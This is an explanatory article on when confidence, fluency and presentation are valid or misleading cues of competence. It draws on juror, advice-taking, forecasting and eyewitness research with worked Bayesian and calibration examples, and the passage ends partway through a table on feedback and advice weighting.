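# Confidence, fluency and presentation as misleading cues of competence

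## Why would a judge rely on how something sounds or looks?

People often have to judge answers, forecasts or performances without the knowledge to assess them. They tend to rely on things anyone can notice, such as how sure the speaker sounds, how easily the text reads or how the performer looks. Psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars have studied when these signs are a fair guide to competence and when they mislead people. The question now also applies to AI systems, which can write fluent, confident prose whether or not the content is right.

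Jurors in a civil trial can have to choose between experts whose claims they cannot check. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour videotape of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The defence conceded that he had come into contact with them at work, so the only remaining question was whether they had caused the cancer. Two professors, one for each side, disagreed about this, and the jurors had no way to check the toxicology themselves.

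The experimenters made four versions of the tape. The plaintiff's professor had either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or a more modest career, and he spoke either plainly or in jargon. He talked about liver damage and diseases of the immune system in the plain version, and about "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy in both spleen and thymus" in the jargon version. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and jargon versions conveyed equivalent information.

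When the professor spoke plainly, his credentials made no reliable difference. When he spoke in jargon, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if he was eminent and 64% if he was not. On average, the first group put the chance that PCBs had caused the cancer at 96%, and the second put it at 49%. These groups were small (12 and 16 jurors), and the p-value of .001 that Cooper and colleagues report for the gap in verdicts is far too low for groups of that size. The interaction between credentials and wording is a firmer result, and it is clearer in the probability estimates than in the verdicts. Jurors who could not follow the evidence seem to have relied on the professor's credentials instead.

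The *substance* of an answer or performance is the truth, soundness or skill that makes it good. A *surface cue* is a feature that a judge can observe without being able to assess the substance. The professor's credentials, tone of voice and suit are all surface cues.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman treats the juror's position as a general problem. Socrates raises it in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) imagines a novice who must choose between two experts and has no opinion of his own on the matter that he would trust. Much of what each expert says is "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't tell whether it is true. He also struggles to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which is usually what the experts are disputing. But he can watch how they argue. If one has a reply to every objection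 and the other has none, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman is much warier of quickness and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that a judge can infer expertise even from good replies. He thinks a convincing rebuttal shows familiarity with the issue and rhetorical skill, and an industry's hired advocate may have plenty of both. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also good debaters. The two philosophers disagree partly about how often the people who argue well also know more, which is a factual question.

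### The lens model

Psychologists commonly frame this question with the lens model. A judge wants to know some hidden quality, such as a patient's intelligence or tomorrow's weather, but can see only cues that are imperfectly related to it. The judge looks through these cues as if through a lens. Egon Brunswik developed the model for research on visual perception, although Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit his colleague Fritz Heider with the original idea.

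*Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is associated with the hidden quality (competence or truth) in a given setting. *Cue use* is how strongly the cue affects judges' assessments, and it may not match the cue's validity.

An early application shows how researchers measure this. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to an inkblot test. Since the patients had also taken a standard IQ test, he could correlate each cue with the real scores, each cue with the clinicians' estimates, and the estimates with the real scores. The last correlation measures each clinician's accuracy as a judge. The median was 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

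Accuracy can be broken down further. Fit one linear formula that predicts the hidden quality from the cues, and a second that predicts the person's judgments from the same cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the resulting equation, which takes a simple form when the errors of the two formulas are unrelated:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ᵢ

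Here *R*ₑ measures how well the cues together predict the truth, *R*ᵢ measures how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and *G* measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with the correct one. If *R*ₑ is 0.5, a judge who weights the cues perfectly and consistently reaches an accuracy of only 0.5. A judge with a *G* of 0.6 and an *R*ᵢ of 0.8 reaches 0.24.

### What a sure tone is worth

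Using a surface cue can be entirely rational, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount. Suppose a juror thinks an expert as likely as not to be competent on the question at hand. Suppose too that competent experts sound sure 80% of the time and the others 40% of the time. Out of 200 experts, 100 of each kind, 80 competent ones and 40 of the others will sound sure. So 80 of the 120 sure-sounding experts are competent, and a sure tone has raised the probability from 50% to 67%. In terms of odds:

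odds after hearing the tone = odds before × (80% / 40%) = 1 × 2 = 2 to 1

Hesitation is informative as well. Only 20 of the 80 experts who sound unsure (25%) are competent. If the juror hears one expert of each sort and knows that exactly one of them is competent, the odds from the two pieces of evidence multiply, assuming that neither expert's tone affects the other's. The odds in favour of the expert who sounds sure are then 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A juror who believed the confident professor on those odds would not be foolish.

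If incompetent experts also sound sure 80% of the time, 160 of the 200 experts sound sure and 80 of those are competent, so the probability that an expert who sounds sure is competent stays at 50%. Only the way incompetent experts sound has changed from the previous example, and a novice is in a poor position to know that.

A cue can therefore mislead in two ways. If its validity is low, even a juror who applies the rule perfectly will often pick the wrong expert. With rates of 80% and 40%, one in three sure-sounding experts is incompetent; with 80% and 60%, it is 43%. This juror at least knows how weak a guide the tone is. Or the juror may give the cue more weight than its validity warrants. Someone who assumes rates of 80% and 40% when both are really 80% will feel 67% sure when the odds are even, and may let the tone outweigh better evidence, such as a conflict of interest. In the lens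 equation, low validity shows up in *R*ₑ and wrong weighting in *G*.

Researchers have found mismatches between the cues people rely on and the cues that are informative. Bhowmik, Back and colleagues (2025), in *Appearing smart, confident and motivated*, had 102 trainee teachers and psychology students watch short silent clips of 45 pupils in physics lessons and rate each pupil's intelligence, motivation and academic self-concept. Two independent raters coded 165 visible features of the pupils. The judges relied heavily on the pupil's sex, an attentive and self-assured expression, and glasses. Sex was related to the pupils' actual characteristics, but the other informative cues, such as a tense or friendly expression, were mostly not the ones the judges used. The judges were less accurate about intelligence than about the other two qualities.

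In Haran and Weisel's *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), participants learned whether a partner had trusted them with points worth money in a game, then received that partner's advice on an estimation task. They followed trusting partners more, even though a partner's generosity in the game is no direct evidence of knowing the answers. As a result, they relied too much on trusting partners when their advice was poor.

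Some surface cues can be useful for judging intelligence. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues in which 198 people rated the intelligence of strangers in one-minute videos. The more accurate raters relied on how clearly the strangers articulated their words, as well as on what they said and the words they chose. A listener can hear clear articulation without understanding the subject.

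### How would a judge learn the right weight?

Judges learn to rely on how something sounds or looks mostly by finding out who was right. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, had 909 people complete 40 rounds of choosing among three priced shapes, where the best choice was the one with the largest area for its price. One shape in each round carried a cue. For some participants, for example, the computer had already selected it. The experimenters varied how often the cue marked the best option without telling participants, and showed the full results after every round. Participants chose the marked option 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more often for each 10-percentage-point increase in the cue's past success rate, depending on the type of cue. That is a small response, but they could also compare the shapes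 directly and so had little need for the cue.

The juror gets no such training, because nobody will say after the verdict whether PCBs caused the cancer. In experiments that Scholten and colleagues review, people who knew little about a setting began by following the cues that stood out, whether or not those cues were valid. A firm voice stands out, so people who have had no chance to test whether it is a reliable cue may give it too much weight.

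People can learn about advisers without seeing the right answers by comparing the advisers' answers with their own. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) studied this with 46 volunteers, who judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots and then heard a virtual adviser's opinion. Even without feedback, the volunteers could tell better advisers from worse ones, provided that their own errors and the adviser's were independent. When both tended to make the same mistakes, the volunteers misplaced their trust in predictable ways.

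A juror who can only guess at the answers can't identify the better expert by seeing which one agrees with him more often. If a judge is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser with probability *b*, then on a two-way question they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% adviser on 54%, so he can gradually tell which adviser is better. For a judge who can only guess, *a* is 0.5, and the probability of agreement is 50% however much the adviser knows. Goldman's novice is in that position, so how the experts sound and look is a large part of the evidence he has.

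### Confidence, ease and presentation

Three surface cues recur in this research and are easy to confuse. Stated confidence is how sure a source says it is of its own answer, in words ("I'm sure", "I think") or as a number. Ease of processing, or *processing fluency*, is how easy something feels to read, hear or understand. It is the judge's own experience, so the same page may be easy for a toxicologist and hard for a juror. Visible presentation covers things such as layout, dress and bearing. Some experimenters have asked people to judge pianists' performances from silent video, which leaves only the visible presentation.

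When a source states its confidence as a number, anyone who later learns the answers can score it, which isn't possible with fluency or presentation. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a forecaster makes 100 predictions at 70% and about 70 come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 come true, the forecaster is overconfident. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is well calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone predict how a coin will land.

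Calibration is also not enough to decide which of two advisers to follow. A person may be right more often when sure than when hesitant, which Pescetelli and Yeung say is common in perceptual tasks, but this doesn't mean that people who generally sound sure are right more often than people who generally sound hesitant. Summarising research on advice, Haran and Weisel call the relation between confidence and accuracy weak to nonexistent, but say that people still follow confident advisers. Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the rule of thumb that a more confident source is more likely to be right.

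Each of these cues needs its own evidence, but some experiments mix them. In *The Sound of Intellect*, professional recruiters and people playing employers rated job candidates as more competent and intelligent when they heard the candidates' pitches than when they read them. A voice conveys confidence and pace as well as words, so the result cannot be attributed to any single cue.

Language that is harder to process can sometimes be more persuasive. In the PCB trial, when the eminent professor testified, jargon persuaded 91% of jurors, compared with 64% for plain speech. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this, and they tentatively suggest that the impressive-sounding language and the impressive credentials reinforced each other.

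A presentation can be more polished without being easier to follow. In *From AI labels to trust*, an experiment with AI-generated instructional videos, better picture quality had no significant direct effect on whether viewers trusted what they saw. The experimenters did not measure how easy the videos were to follow, but both versions may have been clear enough that the sharper picture made no difference to this.

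## Do people follow the more confident adviser?

A person who agrees with a confident adviser may have already held the same opinion. To measure how much the advice changed the person's mind, psychologists use the judge-adviser experiment. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes its usual form. The judge first makes an estimate alone, such as the number of calories in a meal, then sees an adviser's estimate and either keeps or revises the first one. The experimenters often write the advice themselves, which lets them give two groups of judges the same advice and vary only how sure the adviser sounds.

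The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a judge first estimates 600 calories, receives advice of 800 and settles on 660, the judge has moved 60 of the 200 calories between the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it exactly gives 1.

The formula is undefined when the judge and the adviser start with the same estimate. It also ignores direction, so a judge who reacts against the advice and drops to 540 calories also gets 0.3. Researchers often discard such cases, which removes few estimates, since about 95% of final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice. For questions with only two possible answers, Woo uses the change in the judge's confidence instead. If judges become 6 points more confident on average when the adviser agrees with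 them, and 10 points less confident when the adviser disagrees, the adviser's influence is 6 − (−10) = 16 points.

People typically move their estimates only 20 to 40% of the way towards an adviser's. Averaging the two estimates would usually be more accurate, because two people's errors partly cancel out. Psychologists have suggested that people give advice too little weight because they overrate their own ability, and because they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. Giving a confident adviser extra weight may therefore make people more accurate even if the adviser's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, as long as the adviser is about as good as they are.

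In the research that Woo reviews, people generally give less weight to advice when the adviser states low confidence or gives a wide range.

### Choosing between two stock advisers

People often have to choose an adviser before they get any advice. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments on this choice with college students. Two fictional financial advisers each gave the probability that various stocks would go up. The "moderate" adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the "extreme" adviser was overconfident.

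In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), issued before the research was published, reports that both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks, and that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

An invented example shows what such a client gives up. Suppose two advisers make identical calls and 70% of the calls turn out right. One puts 70% on every call and the other puts 90%. A common way to score probabilities is to average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct call as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better:

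moderate adviser: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

extreme adviser: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Someone who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. By this measure, the extreme adviser's overconfidence cancels all the value of their knowledge. A client who only wants to know whether to buy gets the same answers from both advisers, but one who wants to know how much to risk is much better off with the moderate adviser.

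The later experiments suggest that the students believed the more confident adviser knew more, and did not simply like a decisive adviser. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought each adviser was. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls (those on the right side of 50%) the students thought each adviser had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser the students preferred. Price and Stone conclude that people use the confidence heuristic.

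The students were wrong about these two advisers only because the experimenters had made them equally accurate, so confidence did not predict the number of correct calls. If more confident people do tend to know more in everyday life, a student who brought that assumption into the laboratory would have made the same choice. The advisers were also fictional. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, object that such research has mostly used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake for participants.

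Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, ran nine experiments that expressed confidence in everyday phrases instead of percentages, and again found that people took a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy, knowledge and competence. People relied on it more when they were less confident themselves, whether because of the type of task, its difficulty or the timing of the advice. Very confident speakers seemed competent but less likeable, and speakers' confidence still had some influence after people received feedback on performance. If the same holds in court, a confident tone should most sway the jurors who can't follow the toxicology evidence.

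### Why following confidence can pay

Price and Stone didn't know that the term "confidence heuristic" was already in use before their experiments. Thomas and McFadyen had introduced it in 1995 in a purely theoretical paper, *The confidence heuristic*. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, to describe a situation in which both speaker and listener gain from the heuristic.

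Pulford and colleagues summarise an argument by Thomas and McFadyen about two people who have to choose between options and want the same thing. They do best if they both choose the right option, and they would rather agree on a worse one than disagree. One of them has better information but can't easily pass it on, perhaps because it is only an impression that a face looks familiar. Thomas and McFadyen assume that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. They prove that, under these assumptions, the pair will reliably choose the option that is best for both.

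It helps to put numbers on this, and the payments that Pulford and colleagues later used in their own experiments will do. Each member of a pair gets 40p if both choose the right answer, 20p if both choose the same wrong answer, and nothing if they disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers, and that one member would be right 90% of the time alone while the other can only guess. If both follow the better-informed member, each earns 0.9 × 40p + 0.1 × 20p = 38p on average. The alternatives are worse:

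| What the pair does | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Each follows their own evidence | 19p |
| Both follow the less-informed member | 30p |
| Both follow a member picked by coin toss | 34p |
| Both follow the better-informed member | 38p |

A less-informed member who bluffs and wins the argument gets 30p instead of 38p. Neither member has a reason to exaggerate, so the listener has good reason to take confidence at face value, and doing so can benefit both of them.

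The table also shows that most of the gain comes from simply agreeing. A pair that picks its leader by coin toss earns 34p, against 19p for a pair whose members each follow their own judgement. Confidence that reliably identifies the better-informed member adds another 4p. With these payments, people have a strong incentive to give in to somebody, which matters when interpreting the experiments.

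A used-car buyer is in a different position. The dealer may know far more about the car, but the buyer knows that the dealer gains by sounding sure whatever the car's condition.

### Pairs with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues tested whether real pairs behave as Thomas and McFadyen assumed. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a criminal from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the kind British police make from a witness's description, and couldn't see their partner's. In 16 of the 23 rounds, one student had a good likeness and the other had one that didn't strongly resemble any of the faces. The students talked for up to two minutes and then wrote their answers separately.

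In the second experiment, 82 students did an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The experimenters secretly gave the two students in each pair slightly different targets. One student's target was close in size to one of the shapes, and the other's was halfway between the two. The third experiment used the same task with 78 students. Some pairs talked face to face, and the others typed messages from separate rooms.

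| Task | Both chose the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Both chose another answer | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, spoken or typed | 85% | 10% | 6% |

So the member with strong evidence usually prevailed, which mostly led the pair to the right answer. In all three experiments, students also reported more confidence when they had strong evidence. With the faces, their confidence averaged 70 out of 100 when their evidence was strong and 57 when it was weak.

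The table does not show that confidence was much more persuasive with shapes than with faces, because a person guessing between two shapes will be right half the time. In pilot studies without any discussion, people with weak evidence chose the right shape 53% of the time but the right face only 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, people with weak evidence chose the right face 60% of the time, a very large increase. The 61% in the table probably also understates the better-informed member's influence. Even with a good likeness, people working alone missed the right face about a quarter of the time, and if a better-informed member talked a partner into the wrong face, the experimenters counted this as a win for the partner.

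It is harder to tell whether confidence itself persuaded the students. The experimenters varied the evidence but didn't control how the students expressed themselves. A student with a good likeness could also describe the ears and hairstyle, and many did so in great detail. Since the students rated their confidence only after the discussion, the ratings don't show how sure they sounded during it. The shapes offer cleaner evidence because there was little to describe. In some of these conversations, one student suggested an answer and the other agreed.

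Price and Stone had instead varied the advisers' confidence while keeping the number of correct calls the same. Their results show that confidence can make an adviser seem better without any extra knowledge, while Pulford's show that the more confident person often does have better evidence when people have a common interest, and neither experiment could have shown both.

### Who answers first

Pulford and colleagues had expected pairs to do better face to face than by typing, because they could pick up on each other's expressions and tone of voice. They found no significant difference (*p* = 0.78) and concluded that people convey confidence mainly through words. With only 39 pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. But typing clearly didn't stop the better-informed member from prevailing, even though pairs who typed usually didn't discuss how sure they were.

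The pairs seem to have relied on timing instead. The member with strong evidence was the first to suggest an answer in 73% of rounds, so in this setting answering first was a fairly valid cue to who was better informed.

Students who more often suggested an answer first got their way more often, and the correlation was about as strong when their evidence was weak (0.43) as when it was strong (0.40). Speaking first had no significant relation to getting one's way. Students who spoke first without giving an answer were often unsure and were asking what the other person thought.

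Dominant students, and those who scored low on openness to experience, won more often when their evidence was weak. This would be a worrying exception if it held up, because it would mean a forceful manner can replace knowledge. However, it comes from one analysis of several personality traits at once, and assertiveness made no difference in the first two experiments.

### When one side gains by misleading the other

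*Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025) reports on a version of the shape task that gave people a reason to mislead each other. Each member of a pair stood to win £30 if both chose the right shape and £20 if both chose the wrong one. If only one was right, that person stood to win £60 and the other nothing or £10. A lottery at the end decided who was paid. The analysis covers 108 students, who each had strong evidence in 12 rounds.

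Outright lying was uncommon. The better-informed students suggested the right answer first in 63% of rounds and a wrong one in 6%. In the other 31% they waited for their partner to suggest something. The paper treats this waiting as a deceptive signal, since someone who holds back seems less sure and so less worth following.

Its own figures give that idea only limited support. Partners chose the right answer 80% of the time when the better-informed student gave it at once, and 78% of the time when the student waited before giving it. Waiting made little difference unless a lie followed. When a student lied at the start and kept to the lie, only 19% of partners chose the right answer.

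The less-informed students chose the wrong shape in about 26% of rounds, mostly because they distrusted a partner who had told them the right answer. They still did considerably better than they would have by guessing, so it was worth listening to their partner even when the partner could profit from misleading them.

Advisers also state more confidence when they compete for influence. Woo describes studies by Hertz and colleagues (2017) in which participants competed with another adviser for the same client's attention and became more overconfident after the client chose their rival. If advisers who are losing clients express more confidence whether or not they know more, confidence becomes a less reliable sign of knowledge, and a client can't see that this has happened.

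### When less confidence looks more expert

Some people take high confidence as a bad sign. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, compared people with different scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. A high score suggests that a person checks their first thought. Low scorers thought highly confident forecasters were more expert, as the confidence heuristic predicts. High scorers tended to think moderately confident forecasters were more expert, and to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence.

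The reversal appeared both when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. The research covered financial advice, product performance and sports results. The reversal disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. It therefore requires a reflective judge and a situation in which a competent forecaster would have doubts.

This makes sense under Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a particular stock will rise next month. Hardly anyone can know that, so competent forecasters may make such a claim less often than incompetent ones do. If 10% of competent forecasters and 30% of the others would say it, then for a judge who began with even odds:

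odds that the forecaster is competent = 1 × (10% / 30%) = 1 to 3

The probability of competence has fallen from 50% to 25%. If the forecast is instead that a champion will beat a beginner, a competent forecaster ought to be 95% sure, and hesitation would look odd. The percentages are invented, but they show how the same stated confidence can be evidence of competence in one setting and of incompetence in another. On this reading, reflective judges also use confidence as a cue, but they consider how confident a competent person would be.

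Other research suggests that people often accept uncertainty when an outcome is hard to predict. Woo reviews experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2018) on sports results and stock prices, in which people were not put off by cautious wording or a range of outcomes. Woo also reviews a study in which investors found forecasts more credible when they were given as ranges instead of single figures.

It is less clear who makes the reversal. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a higher "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking, more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. That seems to be the opposite of what Palmeira and Heath found. But Price and Stone asked people whether they like thinking, while Palmeira and Heath tested whether people catch a tempting mistake. A person could easily score high on the first measure and low on the second.

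People don't seem to notice every mismatch between an adviser's words and the situation. Woo tested whether judges prefer an adviser who says "I'm certain" about matters of fact and "there's a high chance" about matters of luck. Five experiments gave only limited evidence that they do. In three others, judges often became less confident when an adviser agreed with them but sounded unsure even though the evidence seemed clear. This happened most consistently when the adviser was an expert and much less sure than the judge.

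When an adviser makes several forecasts, the variation in their confidence is another cue. One forecaster might be 85% sure about each of four football matches, while another gives 55%, 60%, 75% and 90%. The second is less confident on average (70%) but seems able to tell easy matches from hard ones. Palmeira and Heath found that greater variation made advisers seem more expert, and could do so even when their average confidence was lower.

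Listeners have some reason to value variation in confidence, because a forecaster who is equally sure about everything doesn't help them decide which forecasts to rely on. But the variation is useful only if the more confident forecasts are right more often. An adviser who picked the four percentages at random would seem just as discerning until the outcomes were known.

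## Does confidence show accuracy, and are confident but wrong advisers found out?

A listener can use confidence to decide which of one person's answers to rely on, or which of two people to believe. The first use depends on the within-person correlation, which measures whether the answers a person is surer of are more often right. The second depends on the between-person correlation, which measures whether people who are surer overall are right more often. Either correlation can be strong when the other is zero.

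Suppose two people each answer ten questions. Each gets four right out of the five they feel surer about, and two right out of the other five. The bold one reports 95% confidence in the surer answers and 75% in the rest, while the cautious one reports 70% and 50%. Confidence is a good guide to which of each person's own answers are right, since 80% of the surer ones are correct and only 40% of the others. But it is useless for choosing between the two people, because both get six right even though the bold one's confidence averages 85% and the cautious one's 60%. A listener who hears the bold one say 75% and the cautious one say 70% will probably follow the bold one, whose answer is only half as likely to be right.

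Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite research by Stephenson in which the within-person correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.48, though it varied a lot between individuals. They were not sure that this would apply to people who had seen a crime. A witness who thinks "I was there, so I should know" may fill in details they don't remember or exaggerate how sure they are.

People also differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) describes these differences as wide and consistent. So when one stranger sounds surer than another, the listener can't tell how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from temperament.

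### Eyewitness identification

An eyewitness usually makes a single identification. A court can't compare it with the same person's other answers, so it has to ask whether more confident witnesses are more often right. Jurors seem to assume that they are, since Penrod and Cutler reported in 1995 that jurors give more weight to confident testimony. Many psychologists thought this was a mistake, because early experiments had mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.2 between confidence and accuracy. Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments in 1995 and found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who had picked someone from a lineup, but courts continued to hear that the relation was weak.

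Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that a correlation is the wrong measure. It can be low even if every witness is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the witnesses say 80% and are right 80% of the time, and the other half say 60% and are right 60% of the time. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and measuring spread by the standard deviation:

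correlation = spread of confidence / spread of accuracy = 0.10 / 0.46 = 0.22

The correlation is low only because the witnesses' confidence doesn't vary much.

A court needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty, given how sure the witness was. In the experiments, people watch a staged crime and then see a lineup of one suspect and several "fillers", who are known to be innocent. Usually half the lineups contain the culprit. Wixted and Wells count how often witnesses at each level of confidence picked a guilty or an innocent suspect, and leave out anyone who picked a filler, because the police wouldn't charge a filler.

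A reanalysis covered 15 experiments that used a 100-point confidence scale. When witnesses were 90–100% sure, the suspect they picked was the culprit 97.1% of the time on average, and at least 94.2% of the time in every experiment. When witnesses were 0–20% sure, the average was 63.7%, not far above the 50% that random picking would give.

Leaving out the fillers changes these figures a lot. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who picked someone and were 90–100% sure were right 84.9% of the time. Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells usually estimated how many witnesses would have picked one by dividing the number of picks from culprit-free lineups by the number of people in the lineup. With six people, this would raise the odds of being right from 5.6 to 1 to about 34 to 1, or 97%. Even very sure witnesses make quite a few mistakes, but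 in a fair lineup most of the people they wrongly pick are fillers, whom nobody will prosecute.

This protection disappears if the suspect stands out. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, highly confident identifications were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% in fair lineups. Wixted and Wells say they can't explain why accuracy was lower than usual even in the fair lineups.

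The figures also depend on how often lineups contain the culprit. If only a quarter did, the same witnesses' highly confident identifications would be right about 92% of the time instead of 97%, and their least confident ones about 37% instead of 64%. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that fewer than half of real lineups may contain the culprit.

### Why witnesses sound surer in court

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first saw his photograph in a lineup, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said "I think this is the guy". The police encouraged her choice, and she became surer. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident from the start.

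This pattern is common among known wrongful convictions. Garrett examined cases in which eyewitnesses had misidentified people whom DNA evidence later exonerated. The witnesses were all highly confident at trial, but most had been unsure at first.

In experiments, telling a mistaken witness "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the witness's confidence by about one standard deviation on average. The same comment has less effect on witnesses who were right, so the two groups become harder to tell apart by their confidence. Witnesses also misremember how sure they were before the comment, so a lawyer can't recover their original confidence by asking about it at trial. Preparing for cross-examination can inflate confidence too, perhaps because a rehearsed memory comes to mind more easily and feels truer.

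People who run lineups can raise a witness's confidence without meaning to. Garrioch and Brimacombe led some lineup administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he wasn't in the lineup. When these administrators' witnesses picked the person in that position, they were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. All of the administrators said they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses said they had received none.

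Wixted and Wells therefore limit their claim about high confidence to a first identification under good conditions. The lineup should have only one suspect, who doesn't stand out, and the witness should be told that the culprit may not be in it. The person running the lineup shouldn't know who the suspect is, and should record the witness's confidence immediately. Many American police forces didn't follow all of these practices when Wixted and Wells wrote.

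Because of the wrongful convictions, some courts tell jurors to distrust confidence altogether. New Jersey's instructions call it "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells object that jurors then miss a useful warning, because a hesitant first identification carries a high risk of error no matter how the police ran the lineup. If Cotton's jurors had ignored confidence, they would also have had to ignore Thompson's five minutes of hesitation.

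### What happens after a confident error

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how a confident witness's error about something the jury can check affects the credibility of the rest of their testimony. The participants were college students, according to another summary by Tenney and colleagues. The British Psychological Society describes a scenario about a car accident in which participants at first found the more confident of two witnesses more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible.

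It is reasonable to treat the two mistakes differently. A witness who was sure about the morning and wrong has shown that their certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right, so their certainty about the accident deserves less weight. The hesitant witness's mistake gives no such reason to doubt what they say firmly.

*The benefits of knowing what you know* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) concludes that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they have evidence about how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts. If so, the confidence heuristic is a starting assumption that people can drop.

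It takes some effort to stop trusting a confident witness who has been wrong. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes a related experiment about a broken window. One witness said she knew the ball was red, and another said she thought it was maybe blue. Both were otherwise confident, but they blamed different children. After learning that the ball was white, adults switched to believing the witness who had hesitated about its colour. Five- and six-year-olds still believed the witness who had been sure of everything, and so did adults under extra mental load. A juror trying to follow two toxicologists is also under some mental load, and may do the same.

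In experiments with 662 children, Birch and colleagues found that children from about age four preferred a person whose confidence was justified to one whose confidence was not. But even seven- and eight-year-olds didn't distinguish between people who had good reason to hesitate and people who hesitated although they knew the answer.

### When checking is free, impossible or costly

Participants in the witness experiments were told about the errors. Outside the laboratory, people often have to find errors themselves or never learn of them. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested how much this difference matters.

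In the first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either very sure (95% on average) or unsure (30%), and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weight after each one.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the confident adviser's credibility at 4.00 when the advice had been right and 2.23 when it had been wrong. They rated the unsure adviser at 3.67 and 2.84. Confidence therefore raised an adviser's credibility by 0.33 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 0.61 points when it was wrong.

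People moved 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's estimates and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved. The confident adviser who was always wrong lost more credibility than the unsure one, but did not clearly lose more influence. Stanciu and Fiser suggest this is because participants have nothing to gain from paying attention to an adviser's confidence if the adviser is always right or always wrong.

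The second study had 377 participants and varied whether they could find out if the adviser was right. Some found out for free, some never found out, and others could pay one lottery ticket to check the advice on the next photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets from a photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight of confident advice | Weight of unsure advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
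| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

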